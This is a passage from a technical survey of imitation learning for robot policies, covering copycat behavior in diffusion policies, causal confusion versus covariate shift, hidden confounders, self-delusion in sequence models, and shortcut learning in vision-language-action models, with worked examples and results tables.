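Many recent robot arms run on *diffusion policies*. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until they form a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, that fits the observations. This is still behavior cloning, but a diffusion policy can represent several ways of doing the same task, while the older regression policies output a single best guess at the action.

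Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a version of the predictability test on regression and diffusion policies in three simulated tasks. They used a small network to predict each action from only the previous one, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. Regression policies scored above 1, as in the 2020 experiments. Diffusion policies scored far below 1 even though they received long observation histories, and their actions depended on the previous action roughly 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did.

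The remedy, *past-token prediction*, therefore does the opposite of the adversary. It makes the policy output its past actions as well as its upcoming ones, which pushes it to retain information about the past ones. When policies had to predict 16 past actions, the ratio came close to the expert's and success rates rose. In four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops, policies without history averaged 15% success and policies with past-token prediction averaged 70%. Policies with history but no past-token prediction had near-zero success on three of the four tasks.

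The ratio measures how regular a policy's actions are, so a low ratio does not by itself show that the policy neglects the past. A policy that fumbles its grasps will also move irregularly. Torne, Tang and colleagues report that the policies with plain history did fail mainly at grasping and placing objects, while those without history made the wrong decisions, such as replacing the wrong mug.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found behavior on a real two-armed robot that looks more like copying. In one task, the robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. A diffusion policy with plain history sometimes went through the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had succeeded. It was replaying the order of events in the demonstrations instead of responding to what was in the gripper.

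| Success rate with | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle | Drawer search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| Plain history | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Past-token prediction | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| Selected key frames | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 33.3% | 53.6% |

In simulation, plain history did much better, which Mark and colleagues traced partly to the length of the action chunk, the number of actions the policy predicts at a time. In a task where the robot enters a seven-digit code, they tested how accurately the number of buttons pressed so far could be predicted from the policy's internal features. For a policy trained to predict 10 actions at a time, the prediction error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own runs as on expert recordings. For one trained to predict 50,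 it was 2.9 times as high. A policy trained on chunks of 50 still did better when it executed only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from training. A plausible explanation is that the last action is a poor guide to what the expert will do 50 steps later.

Mark and colleagues then trained the policy to predict the number of buttons pressed as an extra task, which should have taught it what it needed to remember. Accuracy improved on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They conclude that the bottleneck is the demonstrations' coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-expert demonstrations contain few of the histories that a robot's own mistakes produce.

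One method replaces the full history with a few key frames chosen by a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text. As a result, a robot that misses the marshmallows three times before succeeding gets nearly the same input as one that succeeds on the first try. With enough demonstrations of the mug task, though, a policy given the full history performed as well as one given only the key frames.

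In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work overstated the harm from history. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different history lengths, amounts of data and network designs. On an easy lifting task, a longer history did no harm with any amount of data. On two harder tasks, it hurt when they used half the usual number of demonstrations, but the harm shrank as they added more. On the marshmallow task, they report a high success rate with plain history, using 100 demonstrations and 92 past steps.

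Network design also mattered. The best design kept a separate encoding of each past moment and let the denoising network draw on all of them. The diffusion transformer, which Torne, Tang and colleagues had used, largely failed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this could explain the earlier criticism of plain history. All the policies they trained predicted past actions, yet some still failed, so past-token prediction is not sufficient. Some of its reported benefit came from training the image encoder on short histories and then freezing it, a step meant only to save memory. Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing the encoder made policies with history substantially worse.

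Agarwal and colleagues also distinguished failures of memory from failures of skill. In two of their tasks, a robot had to move a block to the center and later return it to its original position. Policies with a long history that completed both moves usually returned the block to the right place. They failed mostly because they could not handle the block, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting to limited data followed by covariate shift. They say that no one has yet rigorously tested diffusion policies for causal confusion.

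### Policies built on pretrained models

A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions. *ContextVLA* (Jang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that saw one frame with policies that saw eight, on a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg. An ordinary diffusion policy did much worse with eight frames, but two vision-language-action models, π₀ and GR00T N1.5, did not. The researchers varied which parts of the network started out pretrained and found that the pretrained vision-language model was the key factor. They suggest that vision-language models already extract useful information from a series of images.

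The paper's method averages the past frames into a single token to save computation. On a real-robot task that required picking up and placing an object twice, π₀ succeeded 65% of the time with this method and 25% with a single frame. The gain shows that the model can use its history, though a single frame may not reveal how many times the robot has already placed the object.

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) report similar results with a larger model in *MEM*, which describes a memory system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. During pretraining, the model received six observations spaced one second apart. It performed as well as the company's model without memory on tasks that require dexterity but no memory, even though the developers used no objective designed to prevent copying. They credit the variety of the training data, which included robot recordings of differing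 quality and speed as well as internet videos. A version given memory only in the final stage of training did substantially worse on tasks that need memory. The developers ran these evaluations themselves, and they measured task success rather than the model's reliance on its past actions. The spacing may also have helped, because frames a second apart reveal less about the last action.

*MEM* had a related problem with its written memory, which records what the robot has done so far. One version listed all the instructions the model had given itself. In the demonstrations, an instruction such as "pick up bowl" usually appeared once, because the human operators seldom failed. When the robot failed, the model repeated the instruction, and the list soon looked unlike anything in training. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues got better results by training the model to write a short summary that leaves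 out failed attempts, so the memory stays the same until the robot has picked up the bowl.

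## Hidden causes, shifted inputs or too little data

Failures called "causal confusion" may have different causes. De Haan and colleagues argue that the policy has learned the wrong causal model, so removing the nuisance variable from its input should help even with the same recordings. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures in De Haan and colleagues' 2019 experiments to covariate shift combined with limited data or an unsuitable network, rather than to a causal error. If so, wider recordings and a better-fitting network should close the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's. A policy can also fail because the expert responded to something the policy cannot observe, in which case collecting more recordings will not close the gap.

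### The case against a causal diagnosis

Write s for the present state and a for the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues argue as follows:

1. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder of s and a.
2. There is confounding between s and a only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s), that is, if someone who set the state in an experiment would find different actions from someone who merely watched.
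3. In the 2019 experiments the policy observes all the variables, so the two probabilities are equal.
4. When they are equal, cloning is *consistent*: with unlimited recordings that include every state, and a network that can represent the expert's policy, it recovers that policy.
5. If a clone fails in these experiments, it must have had too few recordings or an unsuitable network.

Step 3 is consistent with the brake-light example. Taken alone, the light coincided with braking in the recording but not when a passenger worked the switch. But the driver brakes for a pedestrian whether the light is on or off, so for a policy that sees the road clearly, it makes no difference who turned the light on.

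The network still has to learn this from the recording, where following the light is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 frames. Spencer and colleagues describe the prediction error as low on average but concentrated in situations that the policy will often encounter once it drives.

To test plain cloning, they trained clones on 25 expert runs per task, with and without the previous action as an extra input.

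| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

The extra input did no harm in MountainCar, one of the five tasks from 2019. It lowered the average reward by 17% on Walker2d and 13% on Ant, but the results with the extra input varied by more than that. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found weak cloning, and they report reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. These results support their diagnosis for the simpler control tasks. Their paper lists no results with the previous action for Hopper or the Atari games, where the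 2019 effect was also clear.

### Three regimes and a correction by simulator

Cloning can still fail badly in practice, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by how hard the failure is to repair. As before, T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. They add C, an upper bound on how many times more often the policy visits any state than the expert does.

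| Regime | Can the network represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the policy visits? | Extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | none, once ε reaches 0 | more recordings, a larger network |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, if only rarely | at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | up to T²ε | new answers from the expert |

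In the earlier case of a 100-step task with ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the Goldilocks bound allows up to 0.5 extra mistakes if the policy visits no state more than five times as often as the expert does. The bound in the hard regime allows up to 10.

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is the proposed method for the Goldilocks regime. It uses a simulator and the existing recordings, and needs no further input from the expert. In its simplest version, ALICE runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates the ratio of how often the policy visits each state to how often the expert does. It then weights each recorded example by that ratio, trains a new policy, and repeats, keeping the losses from earlier rounds.

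The brake-light example shows why this can work. Suppose the current policy follows the light and so never brakes, and that there is a pedestrian ahead in 10% of its frames, as in the recording. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

| Situation | Share of the driver's frames | Share of the policy's frames | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | 9.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Pedestrian, light off | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
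| Clear road, light on | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Clear road, light off | 89.5% | 90% | about 1 |

These weights raise the light rule's error from 1% to 10% but leave the error of the policy that watches the road at 3%, so training now favors that policy.

With the weights, the best combination of the two cues also starts to brake, which it never did before. When the light is off but the road seems to require braking, the few frames where braking really starts now count for about 97 and the misreadings still count for about 27, so braking becomes the better prediction. Whoever computes the weights must be able to tell a real pedestrian from a misreading, which is possible if the pedestrian is visible in the image and the network merely fails to detect it.

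If γ is the error in the estimated ratios, this version's performance gap from the expert is at most Tu(ε + γ), which no longer contains T² or C. A second version trains the policy to reach the same next states as the expert, which works if the policy can get back to the expert's path in one step. A third version combines the two. The evidence for ALICE is theoretical. Spencer and colleagues report no measured gain, because plain cloning already did so well on the standard tasks that it left little room for improvement.

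### What the causal description adds

Step 4 of the argument assumes that the recordings include every state, which real recordings never do. If a state never occurs, P(a | s) is undefined there, so it cannot equal anything. Suppose no recorded frame showed a pedestrian with the light off, or a clear road with the light on. "Brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" would then fit the recordings equally well, and more recordings of the same kind would never separate them. The two rules would produce different actions only if someone changed the light or the road independently of the other, which is the kind of change a causal graph describes. The hard regime already covers much of this objection, since only new answers from the expert help there.

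A causal graph also shows in advance which feature will fail, in this case the light, whereas a diagnosis of covariate shift implies only that the inputs will change. But Spencer and colleagues point out that in any interesting task, the policy's actions affect states it needs to know about. For example, a car's position in its lane depends on earlier steering, yet a driver must respond to it. A feature that depends on past actions therefore counts as a nuisance variable only if the graph also shows that the expert did not respond to it.

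When no causes are hidden, the two descriptions are compatible, and much of the dispute is about the word "confounder". But they suggest different first steps. A developer who follows Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis would collect more varied data and try a better network before searching for a causal graph. Agarwal and colleagues found that long histories harmed diffusion policies less as the number of demonstrations increased, which fits that advice.

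Spencer and colleagues accept the causal explanation when there is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the state and the expert's action. They agree that the clone will then perform poorly even with unlimited data.

### When the expert saw more than the policy

Drones that film highways from above record the speed and position of each car, but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers use to decide when to slow down. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) reduces this case to variables that are 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if the recorded traffic and the tail light have the same value, and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always succeeds. The tail light matches the traffic half the time, at random, so the driver's actions look random to an imitator that sees only the traffic. Even if the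 imitator takes each action exactly as often as the driver does, it succeeds only half the time.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) mentions car horns and screeching tires, which human drivers hear but cameras and laser sensors miss. Similarly, a language model can end up guessing if whoever wrote its example answers knew something the prompt leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues ask when imitation can succeed anyway. If the policy receives everything the expert acted on, and no other hidden variable influences both the expert's action and something else in the graph, cloning always matches the expert's performance. For policies with different inputs from the expert, they give a test called the *π-backdoor criterion*:

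1. Draw the causal graph, including the reward, which the recordings do not contain.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
3. Look for a set of inputs, all available to the policy, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

A policy that clones the expert using only the inputs in such a set will earn the same rewards as the expert. If no such set exists, the graph and the recordings are not enough to guarantee that any policy will match those rewards.

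Using a variable as an input normally blocks the paths that run through it. A path through a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on the path point into, is already blocked, and using the collider as an input opens it. For example, a fire alarm that also responds to burnt toast is a collider. Fires and burnt toast are normally unrelated, but if the alarm is ringing and there is no fire, burnt toast becomes more likely.

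In the drone example, the path from the action back through the tail light to the reward stays open because the tail light is not among the policy's inputs. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the reward, the recorded traffic would be enough to imitate the driver.

In a test based on real highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane as a possible input. This variable is a collider because it depends on both the tail light and the weather, and the weather affects the reward. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front nearly matched the expert's distribution of rewards, at a distance of 0.0018, where 0 means identical. Adding the left car's braking as an input raised the distance to 0.2937. Extra information also made the network that saw the dashboard worse, but here the cause was a hidden variable.

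If a problem fails the graphical test, a policy isn't guaranteed to match the expert's performance, but it may still do so when the variables have particular probabilities. In one example, the expert chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and action 1 in the rest, and succeeds 82% of the time. A clone that copies this mixture without the expert's hidden information succeeds only about 70% of the time, but a policy that always chooses action 0 succeeds 82% of the time. We can work this out from the recordings because they include the outcome and an intermediate variable through which the action has its whole effect.

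### A compass that the wind deflects

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a constructed case in which the recordings are unlimited and include every possible input, and the task has only one step, so errors cannot add up. A traveler has to choose between two routes to a goal. The exposed route always succeeds in calm weather and always fails in wind. The sheltered route succeeds three times out of four in any weather. During the expert's demonstrations, it is windy a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed 75% of the time. The expert does not know whether it is windy and has no reason to prefer either route, so it takes the one it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times out of three.

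The policy knows where the goal is but not which way the expert is facing. It has a compass that shows the direction correctly in calm weather and points to the other route in wind. Twelve typical demonstrations look like this:

| | Calm | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert takes the exposed route | 3 (compass points to exposed) | 1 (compass points to sheltered) |
| Expert takes the sheltered route | 6 (compass points to sheltered) | 2 (compass points to exposed) |

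The expert takes the exposed route in 3 of the 5 cases where the compass points to it, and the sheltered route in 6 of the 7 cases where the compass points to that one. Following the compass is therefore the best way to predict the expert's choice. But a traveler who follows the compass takes the exposed route more often when there is wind, which is when that route fails.

When the policy goes into use, there is wind three quarters of the time.

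| Policy | Success in training conditions | Success in use |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Copies the expert's probabilities for each compass reading | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Ignores the compass, takes the sheltered route two times out of three | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Ignores the compass, always takes the sheltered route | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Changing the weights of the examples does not help. Write o for what the policy observes, d(o) for the weight of that observation, and L(o) for the policy's average prediction error there. Training minimizes

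Σ d(o) · L(o)

and since the policy can respond to each observation separately, the best response to each is the same whatever its weight. If the five cases in which the compass points to the exposed route count ten times, the expert takes that route in 30 of 50 cases instead of 3 of 5. Tagor and colleagues prove that this holds for a whole class of cloning methods that weight observations or prepare for the worst possible mixture of them. In the brake-light example, the weights could separate real pedestrians from misreadings. In this one, a policy that sees only the goal and the compass cannot separate a correct reading from a deflected one.

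The change in the wind is also more than covariate shift, which leaves the right response to each input unchanged. When the wind blows three quarters of the time, an expert who behaves as before takes the exposed route in only 1 of 7 cases where the compass points to it, instead of 3 of 5.

Leaving out the compass does help, because the compass is a collider between the expert's direction and the wind, and using it opens a path from the action to the outcome. A policy that ignores the compass and takes each route as often as the expert does matches the expert in any wind. The policy that always takes the sheltered route beats the expert, but only because that route happens to suit strong wind.

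The exact tie between the routes is artificial, and the example comes from an appendix that may not have been peer reviewed, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. Tagor and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes with a hidden wind and a misleading compass. Plain cloning never reached the goal after the wind changed. Cloning without the compass succeeded 77.9% of the time in a medium maze and 39.8% in a large one, compared with 87.6% and 55.9% for the expert.

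For the three other learning methods the researchers compared, policies with and without the compass earned similar rewards as long as the wind stayed as it had been in the demonstrations, so testing under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. In the large maze, the clone without the compass followed the expert's path at first, then drifted off it and could not recover, which is the error that Spencer and colleagues describe. A method that also left out the compass but practiced in the maze reached 58.9%. One task can therefore have both a hidden cause and covariate shift, and each needs its own remedy. Correcting for the hidden cause requires knowing the causal graph, which the researchers did because they built the mazes.

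### Information missing only from the recordings

Sometimes the recordings lack information that the policy will have in use, perhaps for privacy reasons. Suppose hospital records show that doctors gave drug A to 70% of patients and drug B to 30%. Each drug suits one of two types of patient, but the records omit the type. If nobody knows how common each type was, the records fit "A for type 1, B for type 2" and the reverse equally well, and a policy that learns the wrong rule gives every patient the wrong drug.

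In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the missing information has no effect on what happens next and takes at least as many values as there are actions. The recorded sequence of events then contains no trace of it. But if the missing information does not affect the reward, a policy that can practice in the environment can match the expert by reproducing how often the expert visited each state and took each action there, provided the recordings cover every value the information can take when the policy is used.

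*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses *instrumental variables*, which influence the action and affect the outcome only through it. For example, holidays raise both airline ticket prices and sales, so high prices can appear to increase sales in an airline's records. Fuel costs change prices without changing demand, so the price changes they cause can be used to estimate how price affects sales. Shao adapts this approach to imitation learning, for cases where the expert knows some of the hidden variables and the policy has to infer them from past observations.

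### When a model takes its own action as evidence

A hidden fact can mislead a policy even if the policy models the recordings perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts the next item from the items so far, learns from recordings of the expert that omit the prize's location. It correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

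Now the model chooses a box itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because in the recordings an opened box always contained the prize. It would make the same prediction about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*. Their other example is a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as information about the menu, even after the customer has corrected it.

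If θ is the hidden fact, a the model's past action and o what it has observed since, ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor reflects that the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's own choice did not, so that factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the expert opens the right box 90% of the time. The model picks box 1 at random, then sees a clue that points to box 2 and is right 60% of the time, before choosing again. If the model treats its first choice as evidence of which box is right, it gives box 1 a probability of 86% and will probably choose it again. If it treats that choice as an intervention, it gives box 1 a probability of 40%. In the first case, the model resembles a copycat policy, which also repeats its last action.

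Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from confounded recordings because in self-delusion the model predicts the expert correctly. The error arises when the model treats its own action as if the informed expert had chosen it. The error disappears if the model's observations reveal the hidden fact. Otherwise the model should treat its past actions as interventions and its observations as evidence, which requires knowing the causal structure. The researchers report that supervised training can teach this if the error signal reflects the action the expert would have taken, not the action actually taken.

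### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

In this table, "more data" means more recordings of the same expert under the same conditions.

| Diagnosis | Does more data help? | Which intervention helps? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has the wrong causal model, though it observes the true causes | slowly, and not at all if the spurious correlate never separates from the causes | removing the spurious correlate, after finding it through trial runs or questions to the expert |
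| Covariate shift with limited data or an unsuitable network | yes, if the recordings cover the states the policy reaches and the network can represent the expert | expert answers in the policy's own states (DAgger), or new weights from a simulator (ALICE) |
| The expert acted on something the policy cannot observe | no | adding the missing variable, or leaving out inputs that open a path between action and reward |
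| The model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact | no | treating past actions as interventions, or making the hidden fact visible |

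## Backgrounds, distractors and ignored instructions in robot policies

A spurious correlate can also come from how people set up their recordings. Someone who teaches a robot arm to pick up a cup may leave a bowl beside it every time, film each task from a different camera position, or never put two similar objects on the table. These regularities don't depend on the robot's past actions, but a policy can still use them to predict what the demonstrator did.

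### The cup and the bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for teaching robot arms, describes a coffee-making task in which the cup stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. A policy can learn to find the bowl and reach for the spot beside it, which works as long as the two stay together. The researchers found that a robot trained with existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and then could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

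They use linear regression to show why the recordings cannot rule this out. In a simple version with invented figures, all positions lie on a line, and the bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup. Write c for the cup's position and b for the bowl's, so that c = b + 10 in every demonstration. The gripper should go to c, but every rule of the form

target = w · c + (1 − w) · (b + 10)

fits the recordings perfectly, whatever the value of w. With w = 1 the robot uses only the cup, and with w = 0 it uses only the bowl. Now suppose the cup is at 40 cm and the bowl at 10 cm. The first rule sends the gripper to 40 and the second sends it to 20. A rule that uses both equally sends it to 30, where it also misses the cup.

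The general argument has the same form. Let Z be a table of the robot's inputs, with one row per recorded moment. Let U be the human's actions and W* the weights that turn the inputs into those actions.

1. The recordings satisfy U = ZW*.
2. If the robot can calculate some inputs from others, there are nonzero weights V for which ZV = 0.
3. The weights W* + V then fit the recordings exactly as well as W*.
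4. In new scenes that keep the relationship between the inputs, V still contributes nothing, and the robot acts correctly.
5. In scenes that break the relationship, V changes the robot's actions.

In the cup example, V moves weight from the cup to the bowl. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place only add rows for which V also contributes nothing. Dai and colleagues apply the argument to any correlation between inputs, but step 2 requires an exact relationship. If the bowl were somewhere else in even a few demonstrations and the human made no errors, only w = 1 would fit perfectly. A neural network might still learn something close to the wrong rule, because that rule would be wrong only in those few demonstrations.

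### Changing one thing at a time

Vision-language-action models train on recordings pooled from many sources. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* that each source tends to show the same tasks in the same surroundings, so a model can identify the task from the background or camera angle.

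Researchers test how much a policy depends on its surroundings by changing one aspect of the scene while keeping the task the same. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus adds versions of the scenes with a different camera position, lighting or background, or with noise in the image. Kim and colleagues compared models trained only on the original scenes. The models received images from an outside camera but not from a wrist camera, which might have helped when the outside camera moved.

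| Success rate (%) | Original scenes | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 12.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |

The best of these models hardly reacts to a new background, yet all five nearly always fail when the camera moves.

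Newer models do better, but they still succeed less often when scenes vary. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), a study of shortcuts in robot policies, lists results for π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. After training only on tidy scenes, π₀.₅ succeeded in 70.7% of tidy test scenes and 46.0% of scenes with random textures, lighting, clutter, table heights and instruction wording. After training on both kinds of scene, it succeeded in 82.7% and 76.8% respectively.

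Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, varied the objects on the table instead. They trained ACT, a smaller policy that takes no instructions, on two tasks with 100 demonstrations each, with only the object to pick up and the container to put it in on the table. The container stayed in a fixed place in the first task and varied in position in the second. When other objects and containers were added, some of which matched the right ones in color or shape, success fell from 98.5% to 39.5% in the first task and from 99.7% to 14.0% in the second.

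### A shortcut or an unfamiliar picture?

A policy's success rate can fall even if the policy used no shortcut. For example, moving the camera shifts everything in the image, so a policy that attends only to the cup may still misjudge where the cup is. Scenes where the shortcut and the right rule require different actions give better evidence, because the policy's action shows which one it follows.

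Kim and colleagues used LIBERO to test whether a policy follows the camera view instead of the instruction. During training, the policy saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. For testing, the researchers swapped the views. Their baseline, a plain cloned vision-language-action model, never completed the instructed task. It often carried out a task from the group paired with that view in training, scoring 0.73 on their measure of such substitutions. This suggests that the policy used the view to choose a task, since a policy merely confused by the new view should have failed at every task. The same thing happened on a real robot when they swapped the pairing of target color and camera view. The baseline followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and acted according to the view's training pairing in 47.2%.

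Chavan and colleagues scored each stage of the task separately to find where their policy failed. With three other objects of the right color on the table, it picked up the right object only 39.2% of the time. When it did, it went on to lift the object 93.8% of the time and, after lifting it, to place it correctly 95.5% of the time. Two extra containers of the right shape barely affected picking (97.5%), but correct placement after a successful lift fell to 33.9%. The policy had kept its motor skills but often applied them to the wrong object or container. It could not have learned from its training whether color or shape identified the target, because only one candidate was ever present.

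Liu and colleagues held an object close to the wrist camera of a real robot running π₀.₅. During demonstrations, whatever fills the wrist camera's view is usually the target, because the operator is reaching for it. The robot selected the object in 88% of trials when the instruction named that object, and still took it in 68% when the instruction named something else, so the instruction had some influence, but much less than it should have.

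A policy could pass the distractor test by ignoring its wrist camera. When Liu and colleagues removed the camera, the robot took the distractor in only 12% of trials, but it selected the instructed object in just 48%, and overall success fell from 42% to 26%. They therefore devised a score, *GroundFscore*, which requires a policy to ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. It compares the policy's output before and after two kinds of edit:

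- an edit that should not change the action, such as a distractor away from the gripper's path or a paraphrase of the instruction. R is the average change in the action, relative to the size of the correct action.
- an edit that should change the action, such as a different object in the instruction. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes.

The score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

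where both R and S lie between 0 and 1. A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, and scores 0. Out of a possible 1, π₀.₅ scored 0.28 on edits to the image and 0.24 on edits to the instruction.

The instruction edits matter because a policy can learn to use a noun as a shortcut. If a robot's training recordings show it only picking up the bowl and only pushing other things, the word "bowl" is enough to predict a grasp. The robot may then grasp the bowl when told to push it.

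Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with low failure rates in trials that targeted shortcuts, while ordinary task success had a correlation of 0.31. The trials used the same robot task as the edits and some of the same shortcuts, so it is less clear how well the score would predict other failures.

### Telling the policy what matters

In some remedies, the demonstrator points out the causes. In CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the important objects and describes the task aloud. A program uses the markers and the words to find those objects in the video and blacks out everything else. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its network is also trained to reproduce the positions of the markers. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot needs no markers or speech when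 it works alone.

Ten people tested CIVIL by teaching a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained a separate policy for each condition on seven minutes of data. CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for plain cloning.

The test does not isolate the shortcut, because in a third of the scenarios the coffee machine was somewhere the robot had never seen it. The first half of the task gives a cleaner comparison, since the cup always started in the same position. Plain cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, and CIVIL failed in 15%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the randomly placed clutter confused the cloned policy, though it may instead have learned the grasp poorly from only 15 demonstrations.

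A policy can fail even when the right objects have been marked, if the robot has to keep track of them as it works. In four other tasks on a real robot, Dai and colleagues tried a method that needs an outline of the marked object at every moment. It succeeded less than 15% of the time in every task. They suspect that the tracking program often lost the object when the gripper touched it, and that irrelevant details still reached the policy through the full image.

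GABRIL uses the demonstrator's eye movements, so the demonstrator has nothing to mark. Banayeeanzade and colleagues placed an eye tracker under the monitor and turned each gaze point into a soft spot on the image. They added fainter spots for the moments just before and after, because people remember what they have just looked at and often look at things that are about to matter. Training then minimizes

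prediction error + λ · mismatch between network activity and gaze

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The second term rewards the network for being most active in the parts of the image where the human looked. The policy needs no gaze data once training is over.

GABRIL beat plain cloning in 14 of 15 Atari games when the previous action was shown on screen as a digit. The average gain was 27.1%, compared with 13.0% in the normal games. The larger gain with the digit suggests that gaze helps against the spurious correlate, but it is only a partial remedy. In Qbert, GABRIL recovered a little under half of the points lost when the digit was added. In the driving simulator CARLA, it raised the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

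GABRIL assumes that the expert's gaze does not depend on the nuisance variables, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that even experts get distracted. Gaze also shows only where the expert looked, not whether the color or the shape of an object mattered. GABRIL is not designed to stop a policy from copying its last action.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

The other approach is to change the recordings so that the shortcut no longer predicts the action. In the cup example, that means recording a few scenes with the bowl elsewhere.

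Liu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let d be the decision, e the evidence that should determine it, and s the shortcut. What the evidence still reveals about the decision when the shortcut is already known is

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − redundancy

where the redundancy is the part of that information that the shortcut duplicates. If the shortcut duplicates all of it, the policy gains nothing from the evidence. A distractor added to the image lowers the redundancy without changing the correct action. But if the decision never varies in the recordings, I(d; e) is itself zero. A robot that has only ever lifted after closing its gripper cannot learn from edited images what to do when the gripper is empty. Someone has to record that case.

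PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. It inserts distractors into the wrist-camera images, away from the gripper's path. It adds detailed captions that name the object, its position and the operation. It also adds pieces of failed attempts and random movements, each with a description of what the robot actually did. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot, with new layouts of six objects and three containers.

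| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary training | Takes distractor, ordinary training | Success, PerturBot | Takes distractor, PerturBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 48% | 38% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 66% | 28% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 84% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 96% | 14% |

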